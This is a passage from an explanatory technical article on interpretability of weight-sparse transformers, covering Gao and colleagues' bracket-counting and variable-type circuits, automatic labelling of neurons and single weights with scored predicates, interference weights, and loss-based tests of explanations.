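The embedding of the opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in layer 2 adds these up, so that it is active at every opening bracket. The attention head that contains this channel has a query close to zero. It therefore pays equal attention to every token so far and simply takes an average. If the text contains $k$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, the head writes a number proportional to

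$$d = \frac{k}{n}$$

to residual channel 1249. After 10 tokens, a flat list gives $d = 0.1$ and a nested list gives $d = 0.2$.

A head in layer 4 converts this number into a yes-or-no signal, using $d$ as its query. The head has an attention sink, a learned constant in the softmax that absorbs attention when no token scores highly enough. In a flat list, the scores are far below the sink, so the head writes almost nothing. In a nested list, they are far above it, so the head writes to another channel that makes the double closing bracket more likely.

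Anyone who understands this mechanism can predict how to break it. Because the model averages, an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the list look nested to the model. Gao and colleagues tried this, and the model closed the flat list with two brackets instead of one.

On a very long nested list, the model should make the opposite mistake and close the list with only one bracket. With 2 opening brackets among 20 tokens, $d$ falls to 0.1, the value a flat list had after 10 tokens. The intact model did make this mistake on long lists, and its errors tracked the shrinking activation of channel 1249.

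This is better evidence than a low task loss, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a weakness on unfamiliar inputs, then confirmed it in the model before pruning. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that the weakness isn't specific to sparse training. But since models with different wiring also fail on long lists, that failure alone doesn't show that a model uses this circuit. The match with channel 1249 is more specific evidence that this one does.

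The failure also shows why labels need testing outside the task. Gao and colleagues describe channel 1249 as encoding list depth, which fits short lists but not long ones. For longer text, a more accurate label would be the share of tokens so far that are opening brackets. Both labels fit the prompts that a person would naturally write for this task.

Gao and colleagues did some manual simplification to get the circuit down to 7 nodes and 4 edges. In the full model, attention in layer 3 also writes to channel 1249 and seems to amplify what layer 2 wrote. To check that layer 3's contribution was redundant, they replaced it with a multiple of layer 2's, plus a constant. The loss on the training distribution rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they zeroed the contribution. They then removed layer 3's attention from the circuit and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. They did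 something similar for the last MLP block, and they warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition.

An excess loss of 0.0007 nats is small for one channel, and it is reasonable to ignore it when explaining how the model counts brackets. But a complete explanation would need many simplifications. If a thousand of them each raised the loss by this much and the increases added up, the excess loss would be 0.7 nats.

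### Tracking a variable's type

The remaining circuit is for a task that requires tracking a variable's type. A program begins with `current = set()` or `current = ""`, and `current` appears again some lines later. The program should continue with `.add` if `current` is a set and `+=` if it is a string.

This is harder than it looks for a transformer, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first `current` comes before the tokens that show whether the variable is a set or a string, so its position can't store the type. Those later tokens contain the type but don't identify the variable it belongs to.

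The model solves this in two steps. A head in layer 4, which attends to recent tokens, copies the name `current` onto the position of `set()` or `""`, so that position holds both the type and the name. When the name appears later, a head in layer 6 uses it as a query, finds the earlier position where the copied name serves as a key, and copies the type to the later position. The mechanism uses four query-key channels and three value channels.

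Gao and colleagues are more cautious about this circuit. After inspecting it, they say they "believe" the model uses this algorithm, and they present it as an example of a computation that people can partly interpret. The published diagram is a rough sketch that doesn't list every node and edge. OpenAI also says that circuits for more complicated behaviours are harder to explain completely, although partial explanations can still predict what the model does.

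The variable is also always called `current` in this version of the task, so a circuit could pass by detecting that name. A real file may contain dozens of variables that the model has to distinguish by name. The 20 tasks include a version with changing names, but the hand-made explanation is for the fixed-name version.

### Edges that the circuits leave out

The three circuits are small partly because each includes only the connections needed for its task. Gao and colleagues also counted the edges that join the main parts of each circuit to the rest of the model, because they eventually want to find circuits by following edges from one labelled node to the next, without choosing a task first.

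| Circuit | Edges in the published circuit | All edges of its main parts | Edges of parts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing quotes | 9 | 41 | None reported |
| Nesting depth | 4, after simplification | 283 | 1,217 |
| Variable type | No count given | 100 | None reported |

The main parts of the quote circuit are its two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel. The circuit uses 9 of their 41 edges (22 per cent), and the other 32 are unexplained. The six main channels for bracket counting have 283 edges. The simplified account also omits 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last MLP block, which have another 1,217 edges, for a total of 1,500. The seven channels of the type circuit have 100 edges.

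Gao and colleagues selected the quote, type and bracket-counting circuits for their simplicity, but they are optimistic about understanding only the quote circuit without data from its task. They think this may be difficult for the type circuit and would probably be difficult for bracket counting.

An edge that is unused in a task can still be important elsewhere. Take a neuron that reads several channels $x_c$ with weights $w_c$. Let $S$ be the channels that belong to the circuit and $R$ the rest, and write $\bar{x}_c$ for a channel's average value. Leaving out the bias, the neuron's input is

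$$\sum_{c \in S} w_c x_c \;+\; \sum_{c \in R} w_c \bar{x}_c \;+\; \sum_{c \in R} w_c (x_c - \bar{x}_c)$$

Pruning keeps the first sum, replaces the second with a constant and drops the third. The result is accurate when the third sum is small or doesn't affect the choice between the two candidate tokens. This condition may hold for every prompt in a task but fail on other text.

For example, suppose a neuron detects opening quotation marks but also has an input, with a weight of 3, from a channel that is 1 at the start of a web address and 0 elsewhere. If web addresses begin at 1 token in 1,000, this edge contributes 0.003 on average. The pruned circuit treats it as a constant 0.003, and nobody who works only with the task's prompts would notice. But whenever a web address begins, the edge adds 3 to the neuron's input and probably activates it, so the label "detects opening quotation marks"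 is wrong at those tokens.

Unused outgoing edges matter too, because a neuron that helps close strings might also help a later layer decide whether a string is a file name.

Some of the unused edges may do nothing useful and exist only because every neuron and attention channel must keep at least four nonzero weights. But most surviving weights were kept because they were larger than the weights that were removed after training on the whole distribution of code, so it would be surprising if a large majority of them had no function. Finding out which edges have a function requires testing each one.

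Gao and colleagues acknowledge that not every node in their circuits has a single meaning, especially in the more complex tasks. Concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a small amount of superposition may be worthwhile for any network, or that their models may be too narrow, with thousands of channels compared with up to millions of features in sparse autoencoders.

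The strength of an activation can also carry information. The node that represents list depth has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. The activations of some key channels grow steadily through the text, which makes the model attend more to recent tokens. Describing such nodes only as on or off would leave out part of what they do.

### Two possible answers

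A task loss of 0.15 nats is easier to reach here than in general language modeling because the circuit only has to choose between two candidates. Giving each candidate equal probability already yields a loss of 0.69 nats, compared with 7.6 for a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary.

How the two candidates are scored also matters. For two of the three tasks in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), the softmax covers only the logits of those two candidates. Drori repeated the pruning experiments on English stories and doubts that the circuits match what the intact model does.

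Suppose a model gives the correct closing mark a probability of 0.030 and the wrong one 0.001, with the remaining 0.969 going to other tokens. If only the two marks are compared, the correct one gets 0.030 / 0.031, or about 97 per cent, for a loss of 0.03 nats. The ordinary next-token loss at the same position is −ln 0.030, or 3.5 nats. The model distinguishes the correct mark from the wrong one but gives a low probability to the string ending here.

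Scoring the full vocabulary would help only partly, because the prompts already narrow down the answer. In the quote task, every prompt stops where the string should end, so a circuit can use fixed offsets to make both closing marks likely at all times and then only has to choose between them. In a real program, the model must also predict the words inside the string and work out when it ends. In `print("Total cost:", total)`, the quote circuit helps predict only the token that closes the string, not "Total", "cost" or the variable name that follows.

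Most tokens in a file are like this and fall outside all 20 tasks. Even the behaviours the tasks cover account for little of the model's overall performance. The quote circuit's query channel, for instance, accounts for only about 0.00015 nats per token, while the model beats a uniform guess by several nats. Explaining that whole improvement would take an enormous number of such circuits, and the number could grow faster than the loss falls, because the remaining patterns would presumably be rarer and more irregular.

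The code was also easier than usual. Gao and colleagues trained on Python written by two GPT-4 models. About 25 billion tokens were meant to resemble the full range of Python programs, and another 10 billion were especially simple and repetitive. They added the simple code hoping to see interesting circuits in smaller models, and some of their smaller experiments used only that code. A model trained on messier text would probably need more mechanisms for rare cases.

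### The price of sparsity

Sparse training involves a trade-off between how well a model predicts and how small its circuits are. Gao and colleagues plot pretraining loss against average circuit size for models of different sizes. The best models form a frontier where improving one measure worsens the other.

For a fixed total number of weights, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider improves this tradeoff. If the total number of weights grows while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, the circuits get smaller and the predictions get better.

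Extra zeros help because training chooses where the nonzero weights go as well as their values. With $L_0$ nonzero weights among $N$ possible positions, specifying the positions takes roughly $L_0 \log_2 N$ bits. Making $N$ ten times larger adds about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight, so training can choose from more arrangements of the same number of connections. The larger $N$ also leaves each neuron and channel with fewer connections.

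Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. A model with lower loss at the same sparsity is therefore not necessarily easier to interpret.

Circuit size also conflicts with another measure of interpretability, which is how much the task loss rises when every node in a circuit is replaced with a switch that can take only two values. If the loss rises very little, an "on" or "off" label is enough for each node. The results were noisy, but wider models tended to do better, as they do on circuit size. Allowing more nonzero weights also helped, even though it makes circuits larger, so the sparsest model is not the most interpretable by every measure.

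The largest practical obstacle is computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from specialised circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and these circuits can't skip scattered zeros. A program can save work by skipping the zeros, but it then has to use the rest of the chip, which on Nvidia's H100 performs about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with about 989 trillion for the specialised circuits.

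Training takes extra computation because the procedure also computes updates for weights that are currently zero. OpenAI's released *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, which contains the bracket and variable-type circuits, has about 400 million parameters, including the zeros.

Better software could make sparse models more efficient, and Gao and colleagues list several improvements they consider feasible. But they don't expect sparse models with scattered connections ever to be as efficient as dense ones, even on specially designed chips, because fetching individual weights from arbitrary places takes more wiring than moving blocks of weights.

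Computing power is one limit, and another is the unsolved problem of keeping circuits small in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even if everything else went well, Gao and colleagues expect that explanations at the level of single neurons and channels would become extremely large for complex behaviour in more capable models. They allow for the worse possibility that capable models do some things in ways that have no simple description.

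### Loss on ordinary text

The 20 tasks don't directly measure how well these models predict ordinary text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports the full next-token loss of two sparse models. The one from Gao and colleagues has a loss of 2.34 nats on CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code, and one that Drori trained has a loss of 2.98 nats on SimpleStories, a collection of simple English stories. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 10 and 5 per cent for the correct token, far below the 86 per cent that the task circuits reach on their two-way choices.

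This doesn't show that the code model is better, because code and stories are not equally predictable and the models cut text into different tokens. *no_topk*, by asher577, describes a later sparse model trained on Drori's tokenised copy of SimpleStories with a vocabulary of 4,096, twice the size of the code model's. Larger vocabularies generally contain longer tokens, which are harder to guess because they contain more text.

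Suppose a token covers 4 characters on average in one model and 5 in the other. A passage of 1,000 characters is then 250 tokens for the first model and 200 for the second. At 2.34 nats per token, the first model's total is 585 nats, and at 2.98 the second model's is 596. The large difference per token has nearly disappeared. (The token lengths here are invented, and the real ones could tip the comparison either way.)

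The test texts also differ in how they relate to the training data. Drori's model was trained on SimpleStories. The code model's training data isn't public, so CodeParrot is only a substitute for it, and the model may do better on the code it was trained on. Comparing the code model's loss of 3.70 on SimpleStories with Drori's 2.98 would mostly show that a model trained on Python predicts stories poorly. Measuring how much sparsity worsens prediction requires a sparse and a dense model with the same tokens, training data and test text.

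### Sparse models since 2025

No weight-sparse language model published since then appears to be clearly larger than the original ones and still have readable circuits. Gao and colleagues still call scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights a challenge in the version of their work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and so do Barez and colleagues in their survey.

The newer weight-sparse models are mostly small tools for testing methods. The one that asher577 released has two layers and 1 per cent of its weights nonzero. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models small enough for the researchers to extract circuits from them repeatedly. Its main comparison uses a model with 25 per cent of its weights nonzero, compared with about 0.1 per cent in the sparsest of the original models.

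In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made neuron activity sparse instead of the weights. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and allowed only a few neurons to be active at a time. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce one of its predictions. However, this result is about individual predictions, and each neuron can still have many connections.

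*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses much larger models. It further trains existing models of up to 7 billion parameters so that each token attends to few others. The resulting task circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges. But these edges connect whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which each contain many weights, while an edge in a weight-sparse circuit is a single weight. The method makes it easier to see which large components exchange information, but the computation inside each component is still dense.

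## Labelling every node and edge

Pruning explains a model one task at a time and leaves out most of its edges. The alternative is to describe what each node and edge does on ordinary text, regardless of the task. This requires a standard for when a label is finished, and a test efficient enough to run on thousands of nodes and edges.

### What a complete label contains

A node's label has to cover when the node is active and what its value means at that moment, and an edge's label has to cover when the edge matters and what it contributes in those cases.

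Describing an edge's source node isn't enough to label the edge, because the edge can add to a neuron's input on thousands of tokens but change the neuron's output on only a few. Suppose an edge has a weight of 0.5 and its source node has the value 2, so the edge adds 1 to the neuron's input. If the input would otherwise be −6, the neuron stays off and the edge has no effect. If it would otherwise be −0.5, the edge switches the neuron on.

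The difficulty in labelling nodes is explaining their values. Gao and colleagues argue that one must show that a feature is active exactly when some concept is present, and also either explain why it is as strong as it is or claim that the strength has no significance. That claim can be tested. Suppose a neuron's label is "above 1 whenever the token is a variable that holds a string". Swapping any value above 1 for any other such value that the neuron takes on real text should then not harm the model's performance. This is one of the two conditions of causal scrubbing, and the sparse models meet it on some tasks but by no means all.

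In the test with two-valued switches by Gao and colleagues, a node with the value $x$ takes this value instead:

$$\psi(x) = \begin{cases} \ell & \text{if } x < (\ell + r)/2 \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each node has its own $\ell$ and $r$, and the procedure moves gradually from the node's normal behaviour to the hard switch during training.

A node can pass this test on a task and still carry more than two meanings. Suppose the list-depth node is 0 outside lists, 0.1 inside flat lists and 0.2 inside nested ones. With $\ell = 0.05$ and $r = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.125, so the node becomes 0.05 both outside lists and inside flat ones. The bracket task only requires separating flat lists from nested ones, so its loss may hardly change. But if another part of the model uses the node to detect whether the text is inside a list, that part no longer works.

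Such a node needs a label that predicts a number, such as "the share of tokens so far that are opening brackets". Anyone can then compare the predicted numbers with the measured ones. The key channels that grow through a text need a label that depends on position. Gao and colleagues find both kinds of node understandable, but they base this on their own inspection, not on a count.

A label also has to be correct on all text, but only some nodes in the quote circuit have a single meaning everywhere. The others need longer labels, with a clause for each role.

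Gao and colleagues also published passages for some residual channels picked at random after removing dead ones. They call these channels "somewhat interpretable" and add that models like theirs are unlikely to represent very complex concepts. The passages come from the top and bottom 5 per cent of each channel's activations, so they don't cover the middle 90 per cent. But Leo Gao later wrote in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that random neurons are much harder to read than those in the published circuits. Neither judgement comes with a figure for the share of nodes labelled.

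### Automatic labels for nodes

A language model can write labels much faster than a person can. Usually, a program gives the labelling model passages that strongly activate a node and asks for a short description. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced labels of this kind for all MLP neurons and residual channels in OpenAI's sparse Python model. The labels are on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the internal parts of language models.

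Existing labelling programs produced descriptions such as "snippets of code", which fit every node of a model trained only on Python. Lin and colleagues wrote a labelling program for code that gives more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". It labels a node's positive and negative values separately because both have meaning in this model. One neuron has its most negative values on the built-in function `sorted` and its most positive ones on the keyword `for`, so a single label for its high values would leave out its response to `sorted`.

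Every neuron and residual channel now has a label, but nobody knows how many of the labels are right. Lin and colleagues warn that the work has "not yet been fully validated", and they give no pass rate. Ordinary Python files contain comments, names and strings with words that weren't in the model's training data, and these gave top activations that made no sense. The researchers removed or replaced such text before collecting examples, which makes the labels more readable but may make them fit untouched code less well. The labels also don't cover attention channels or edges.

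### Testing one weight at a time

The same announcement mentions Weightpedia, a website where Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim collect examples of what single weights do in the sparse Python model. They aimed to pick nonzero weights at random and write a short Python function for each that predicts when the weight matters. By July 2026 they had automated the process and applied it to four models: the sparse Python model, the two models of simple English stories (one sparse, one dense) from *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, and Pythia-70m, a small public dense model trained on varied text.

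Their procedure first runs the model over a body of text twice, once intact and once with the chosen weight set to zero. Zeroing the weight changes the average loss from $L_0$ to $L_{\text{off}}$. Across the weights they tested, the change ranges from less than a millionth of a nat to about 0.001 nats.

The procedure also computes the KL divergence at every token, which measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the weight is set to zero. It keeps the tokens that account for the top 90 per cent of the total divergence and passes them, in context, to a language model. The language model generates a predicate, a short Python function that returns true or false for any position in a text. For one weight in the MLP block of layer 6, the predicate returns true if the current token is `import` or `from`. The procedure normally collects 100 candidate predicates for each weight and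 keeps the best.

To score a predicate $f$, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim run the model in two more ways. In one run, the weight is at zero everywhere except where the predicate is true, which gives a loss of $L_f$. In the other, the weight is at zero only where the predicate is true, which gives a loss of $L_{\neg f}$. Recovery measures how much of the weight's effect returns in the first run, and inverse measures how much returns in the second:

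$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0} \qquad\qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}$$

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75, inverse is at most 0.25, and the predicate is true at no more than half of all positions.

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.34000 nats and removing a weight raises it to 2.34040, so the weight is worth 0.00040 nats. With the weight restored only at `import` and `from`, the loss is 2.34004. Recovery is then 1 − 0.00004/0.00040, or 0.90. With the weight restored everywhere else, the loss is 2.34034, so inverse is 1 − 0.00034/0.00040, or 0.15. The score is the smaller of 0.90 and 0.85, and the weight passes. A predicate that covered only `import` might bring the loss down to just 2.34018, for a recovery of 0.55, and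 would fail. (These losses are invented. The real `import` weight has an effect of 0.00042 nats, a recovery of 100 per cent and an inverse of zero.)

The sum of recovery and inverse can differ from 1 because removing a weight at one token can also change predictions at later tokens through attention. If it changed only the prediction at that token, the sum would always be 1 and measuring both would be pointless. In most published examples, the sum is close to 1.

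The limit of one half stops a predicate from scoring well merely because it is true at most positions. Without the limit, a predicate that is true at a random 90 per cent of positions would restore about 90 per cent of the weight's effect and leave about 10 per cent for the inverse, so it would score 0.9 despite containing no information. With the limit, a random predicate can't score above about 0.5.

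### How many weights pass

Choosing the best of 100 candidates favours predicates that fit one sample of text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore score the winning predicate again on text that the language model never received. They repeat this on ten separate samples and report what they call a robust rate. A weight counts towards this rate only if it clears the threshold on held-out text and is confidently above a baseline for uninterpretable weights.

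| Model | Kind | Weights with a robust label |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Python | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, stories | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, varied text | Dense | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a version of the same work for an ICML conference workshop, gives higher figures of 17 to 35 per cent for the sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for the dense ones. These are the shares of weights that pass a single check on held-out text. The models rank in the same order on both measures, so the stricter count lowers the Python model from 35 to 15.0 per cent and the sparse story model from 17 to 9.6 per cent. The dense models fall proportionally further, from 9 to 1.5 per cent and from 5 to 0.4 per cent.

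The abstract of the July paper gives another range for the sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent. It doesn't specify which count produced this range, but it can't be the robust count, because both ends are above the robust rates. The label test should use the robust rates, because they exclude weights that passed on a lucky sample.

The repeated samples also show how much of the variation in scores between weights is due to the weights themselves. After subtracting the variation between samples, 85 to 90 per cent remains in the sparse models and 47 per cent in Pythia-70m. About half of the variation in Pythia-70m's scores therefore comes from the choice of text.

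The comparison between sparse and dense models is therefore reliable, and it holds at every threshold the researchers tried, but the absolute numbers are less reliable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the labelling with four language models (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o), and the share of weights that passed differed by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger models finding more labels. The share of weights with labels thus depends partly on which model writes them, and it may rise as language models improve even if the sparse model stays the same.

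All of these rates are estimates from samples of weights. The worked examples from the Python model include input weights of the MLP blocks in layers 0 and 6 and one attention weight. Each estimate holds for the whole model only if the unsampled layers resemble the sampled ones.

### What the predicates leave out

Most predicates check a single token, for example whether it is a digit. Some also check a neighbouring token, such as whether the previous word ends in "-ed", but few reach beyond two or three tokens. None track a property across a whole prompt, such as whether the current position is inside an open string.

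This is partly a limit of the method. One weight in a string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. When predicates could use only the current token, its best score was −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim let predicates also use the eight preceding tokens. They argue that their rates are therefore a lower bound on what the method could find. For instance, a Python function over nearby tokens can't express whether a phrase refers to a person, so a weight with that role would count as uninterpretable even if its role were clear.

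That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't raise the labelled share until somebody writes the richer labels and tests them. The defence also doesn't apply to every failure. Two neurons in the Python model detect quotation marks, and most of their published input weights score above 0.9. But one scores 0.34 and another 0.00, even though the predicates could already use neighbouring tokens.

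The more basic limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a predicate describes when a weight matters but not what the weight does then. For example, one neuron in the Python model is active on numbers, so one would label it "detects digits" from its activations. It has nine nonzero input weights, whose predicates distinguish between single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers and a few other cases. Complete labels would also need to include how much each weight raises or lowers the neuron's activation, and how the neuron's output then affects the prediction.

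The sparse story model has a neuron for which the researchers went part of the way. Its input is highest on verbs of speech such as "announced" and "whispered" and lowest on "is" and "are". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the 20 strongest fall into five groups:

- six positive weights that matter on speech verbs such as "said" and "shouted"
- three negative weights that matter on verbs of thought such as "believed"
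- one weight that matters on "would" and "could"
- seven that matter on commas and full stops
- three that matter on particular words or phrases, such as "as"

This is a better account than "speech-verb detector" because it shows that the neuron actively separates speech from thought. The researchers think the punctuation weights explain much of the drop on "is" and "are", which tend to come soon after a comma or full stop in these stories. Not all 20 weights pass the test individually; the one for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27. The other 66 weights have effects too small for the method to measure, so three-quarters of the neuron's inputs have no label.

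A predicate can also pass while missing a weight's second role, because the loss adds up the weight's good and bad effects. Suppose a weight lowers the loss by 5 units in loop headers and raises it by 4 units in comments, for a net benefit of 1 unit. Restoring the weight only in loop headers keeps the benefit without the harm, so the recovery is 5 and the inverse is −4. The predicate "in a loop header" passes with a score of 5, although it leaves out the effect in comments, which is nearly half of what the weight does.

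The weight for "as" in the story model is a milder case, with a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rightly treat a negative inverse as evidence that a predicate has found a real, localised effect. But it also means that the weight does harm on balance everywhere else, which the label omits. Requiring recovery to be close to 1, rather than just above 0.75, would expose such cases.

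The held-out text came from the same source as the text used to write the labels. The researchers leave open whether a label still holds on different text, for example when a model trained on ordinary Python has to continue a deliberately misleading program.

### Counting the zeros

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most parameters of a sparse model have an explanation once one counts the zeros, since a zero weight needs no further account. The arithmetic is correct. Take a model with a billion weights, of which one million are nonzero, and suppose that 15 per cent of the nonzero ones have good labels. The share of explained parameters is then

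$$\frac{999{,}000{,}000 + 150{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 99.915\%$$

The share is already 99.9 per cent before anyone writes a label. All the labelling adds 0.015 percentage points and leaves 850,000 connections unexplained. Adding more zeros to the model could also raise the share without explaining anything new.

A zero weight between a channel and a neuron guarantees that the channel has no direct effect on that neuron, on any text, and a dense model offers almost no such guarantees. This is a good argument for training sparse models, because zeros reduce the number of labels people have to write. But zeros indicate little about how many of those labels exist, so a labelled share should have only nonzero weights in its denominator. On that basis, the best current figure is 15.0 per cent.

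### Share of weights and share of performance

The share of weights that have labels can differ greatly from the share of the model's performance those weights account for. Suppose one weight has an effect of 0.001 nats and nine others have an effect of 0.000001 nats each. Labelling only the largest covers 10 per cent of the weights but 99 per cent of their combined effect, while labelling only the other nine covers 90 per cent of the weights but less than 1 per cent of the effect.

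In the sparse models, weights with larger effects are more likely to pass. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that most high-impact weights in the sparse models are interpretable, and that few weights in dense models have a high impact. The labelled 15.0 per cent of the Python model therefore probably accounts for more than 15 per cent of the combined effect.

How much a partial set of labels covers depends on how unevenly a model's effects are spread across its weights, and the best measurements of this unevenness come from a dense model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured how much each of 7,765 connections in a one-layer transformer at Anthropic affects the loss on average. They estimate that 2.43 per cent of the connections account for 90 per cent of the total benefit, and 13.6 per cent account for 99 per cent. If a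 sparse model were equally uneven, labelling the 15 per cent of weights that contribute most would cover almost everything that single weights contribute, while labelling a random 15 per cent would cover about 15 per cent of it.

Even the better case would not be full coverage. The effects of changing single weights don't simply add up when many weights change together, so a real test has to replace many parts at once and measure the loss. An average also hides rare events. An average effect of a millionth of a nat may be a tiny change at every token or a change of one nat at one token in a million, and that rare change could be the only evidence of an important mechanism.

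Rounding error also makes very small effects hard to label, because recovery divides by the weight's total effect. If that effect is 0.0000001 nats, an error half that size changes recovery by 0.5, which is enough to turn a perfect label into a failure or the reverse.

### Edges with no useful function

Some edges may have small effects because they do nothing useful. The label test requires a label for every edge, so it needs a way to handle such edges.

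Turner and colleagues show that such connections exist. Their model is an ordinary dense transformer with one layer and about 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. They replaced its MLP block with a network of 4,096 more interpretable features, keeping the small error this introduces as a correction. They then multiplied the model's matrices together to find the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other. This gave about 331 million products, which they call virtual weights.

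Training cannot set all of the model's virtual weights independently. The model has 4,096 tokens, so about 16.8 million virtual weights connect a current token directly to a next token. All of them come from the embedding and unembedding matrices, which together hold about 2.1 million numbers. Training can make the important virtual weights right, but the same numbers then determine the others. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

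In their main example, the model has to finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token makes "utions" more likely. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so this weight can only make predictions worse.

It survives because it hardly ever matters. Turner and colleagues measure how much a weight changes the model's predictions, which they call its effectiveness. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, the formula is

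$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the strength of the source, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text. Take two weights from the same token, so that $s = 1$ whenever the token is present. A weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of 0.00001 gives 0.00008 at each such position. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 gives 0.08, which is a thousand times as much. Other parts of the model make "utions" so unlikely after "IN" that the large weight changes almost nothing. Its effectiveness is about three orders of magnitude below that of the most effective weights from "IN".

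A second measure, helpfulness, is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. If the next token is never $j$, removing the weight changes the loss at each of those positions by

$$\ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-w})\big)$$

With $w = 4$ and $p_j = 0.00001$, this is about −0.00001 nats. Removing the weight lowers the loss, so the weight is harmful, but its effect is too small for training to have removed it.

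The label "when the current token is IN, raises the logit of utions" correctly describes every mechanical aspect of this weight. It would also pass the predicate test if the effect were large enough to measure. The recovery score stays the same for a harmful weight because the numerator and denominator of its formula both change sign. A label can therefore be fully correct about when a weight acts and what it does, even if the weight serves no purpose.

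One answer is to accept "no useful function" as a label, but only for weights that pass a test such as the one Turner and colleagues use. They choose a margin $\varepsilon$ and estimate the weight's helpfulness with a 95 per cent confidence interval. If the whole interval lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the weight's helpfulness is practically zero and it gets the label. If the interval is too wide to tell, the weight stays unlabelled. This separates weights that do nothing useful from weights whose helpfulness is still uncertain, which matters for the 66 unlabelled inputs of the speech-verb neuron.

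The test takes a lot of compute, because one weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Each estimate took a billion tokens of text for a very small model. The margin also has to be very small, because with a million edges and a margin of 0.000001 nats, the combined effect of all the passing edges could still be as large as 1 nat.

A cheaper check is to remove all the supposedly useless weights together. Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective:

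| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

"No useful function" accurately describes the least effective 45 per cent as a group, on text like the training data. It doesn't fit the least effective 85 per cent, because a rise of 0.07 nats means that this larger group contained working parts.

Nobody has made the same measurements on a weight-sparse transformer, and the results may well differ. Its edges are individually trained weights, so they are less likely to be by-products of other weights. But products of sparse matrices can also interfere, and the rule that each neuron keeps at least four weights can preserve useless edges.

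Another of Turner and colleagues' examples shows why even a correct label for each edge may give the wrong picture of a node. One feature of their model is active almost only at line breaks in blocks of code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it tracks position. But position also reaches the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two sum to a nearly constant value. A set of negative weights from spaces and similar tokens controls the feature. Attention signals that the text is code, and the negative weights keep the feature off unless the current token is a line break. Each position weight has a real effect, since removing one would disturb the balance, but because the position effects nearly cancel, an explanation of the feature needs one label for the whole group.

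Among the 7,765 virtual weights in the sample, 47.6 per cent have a positive average effect on performance, and 12.7 per cent have none. Discarding interference and keeping only the clearly helpful weights would still leave tens of millions of connections to explain in a model of 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better way of ranking the weights wouldn't reduce that number much, and that the remedy is to choose different units, in which far more of the connections are useless.

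## Explanations that reproduce the model's loss

Labels that pass individually may still fail to explain the model when combined. The loss test checks them together by running the explanation in place of the model's parts on unseen text.

### Excess loss and loss recovered

The simplest result to report is the excess loss, $\Delta L$. Some researchers convert losses into perplexity, $e^L$, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. An excess loss of $\Delta L$ multiplies the perplexity by $e^{\Delta L}$.

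Many papers report a percentage instead, the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after switching off the parts that the explanation replaces. A perfect replacement scores 100 per cent, one that is only as good as switching the parts off scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero.

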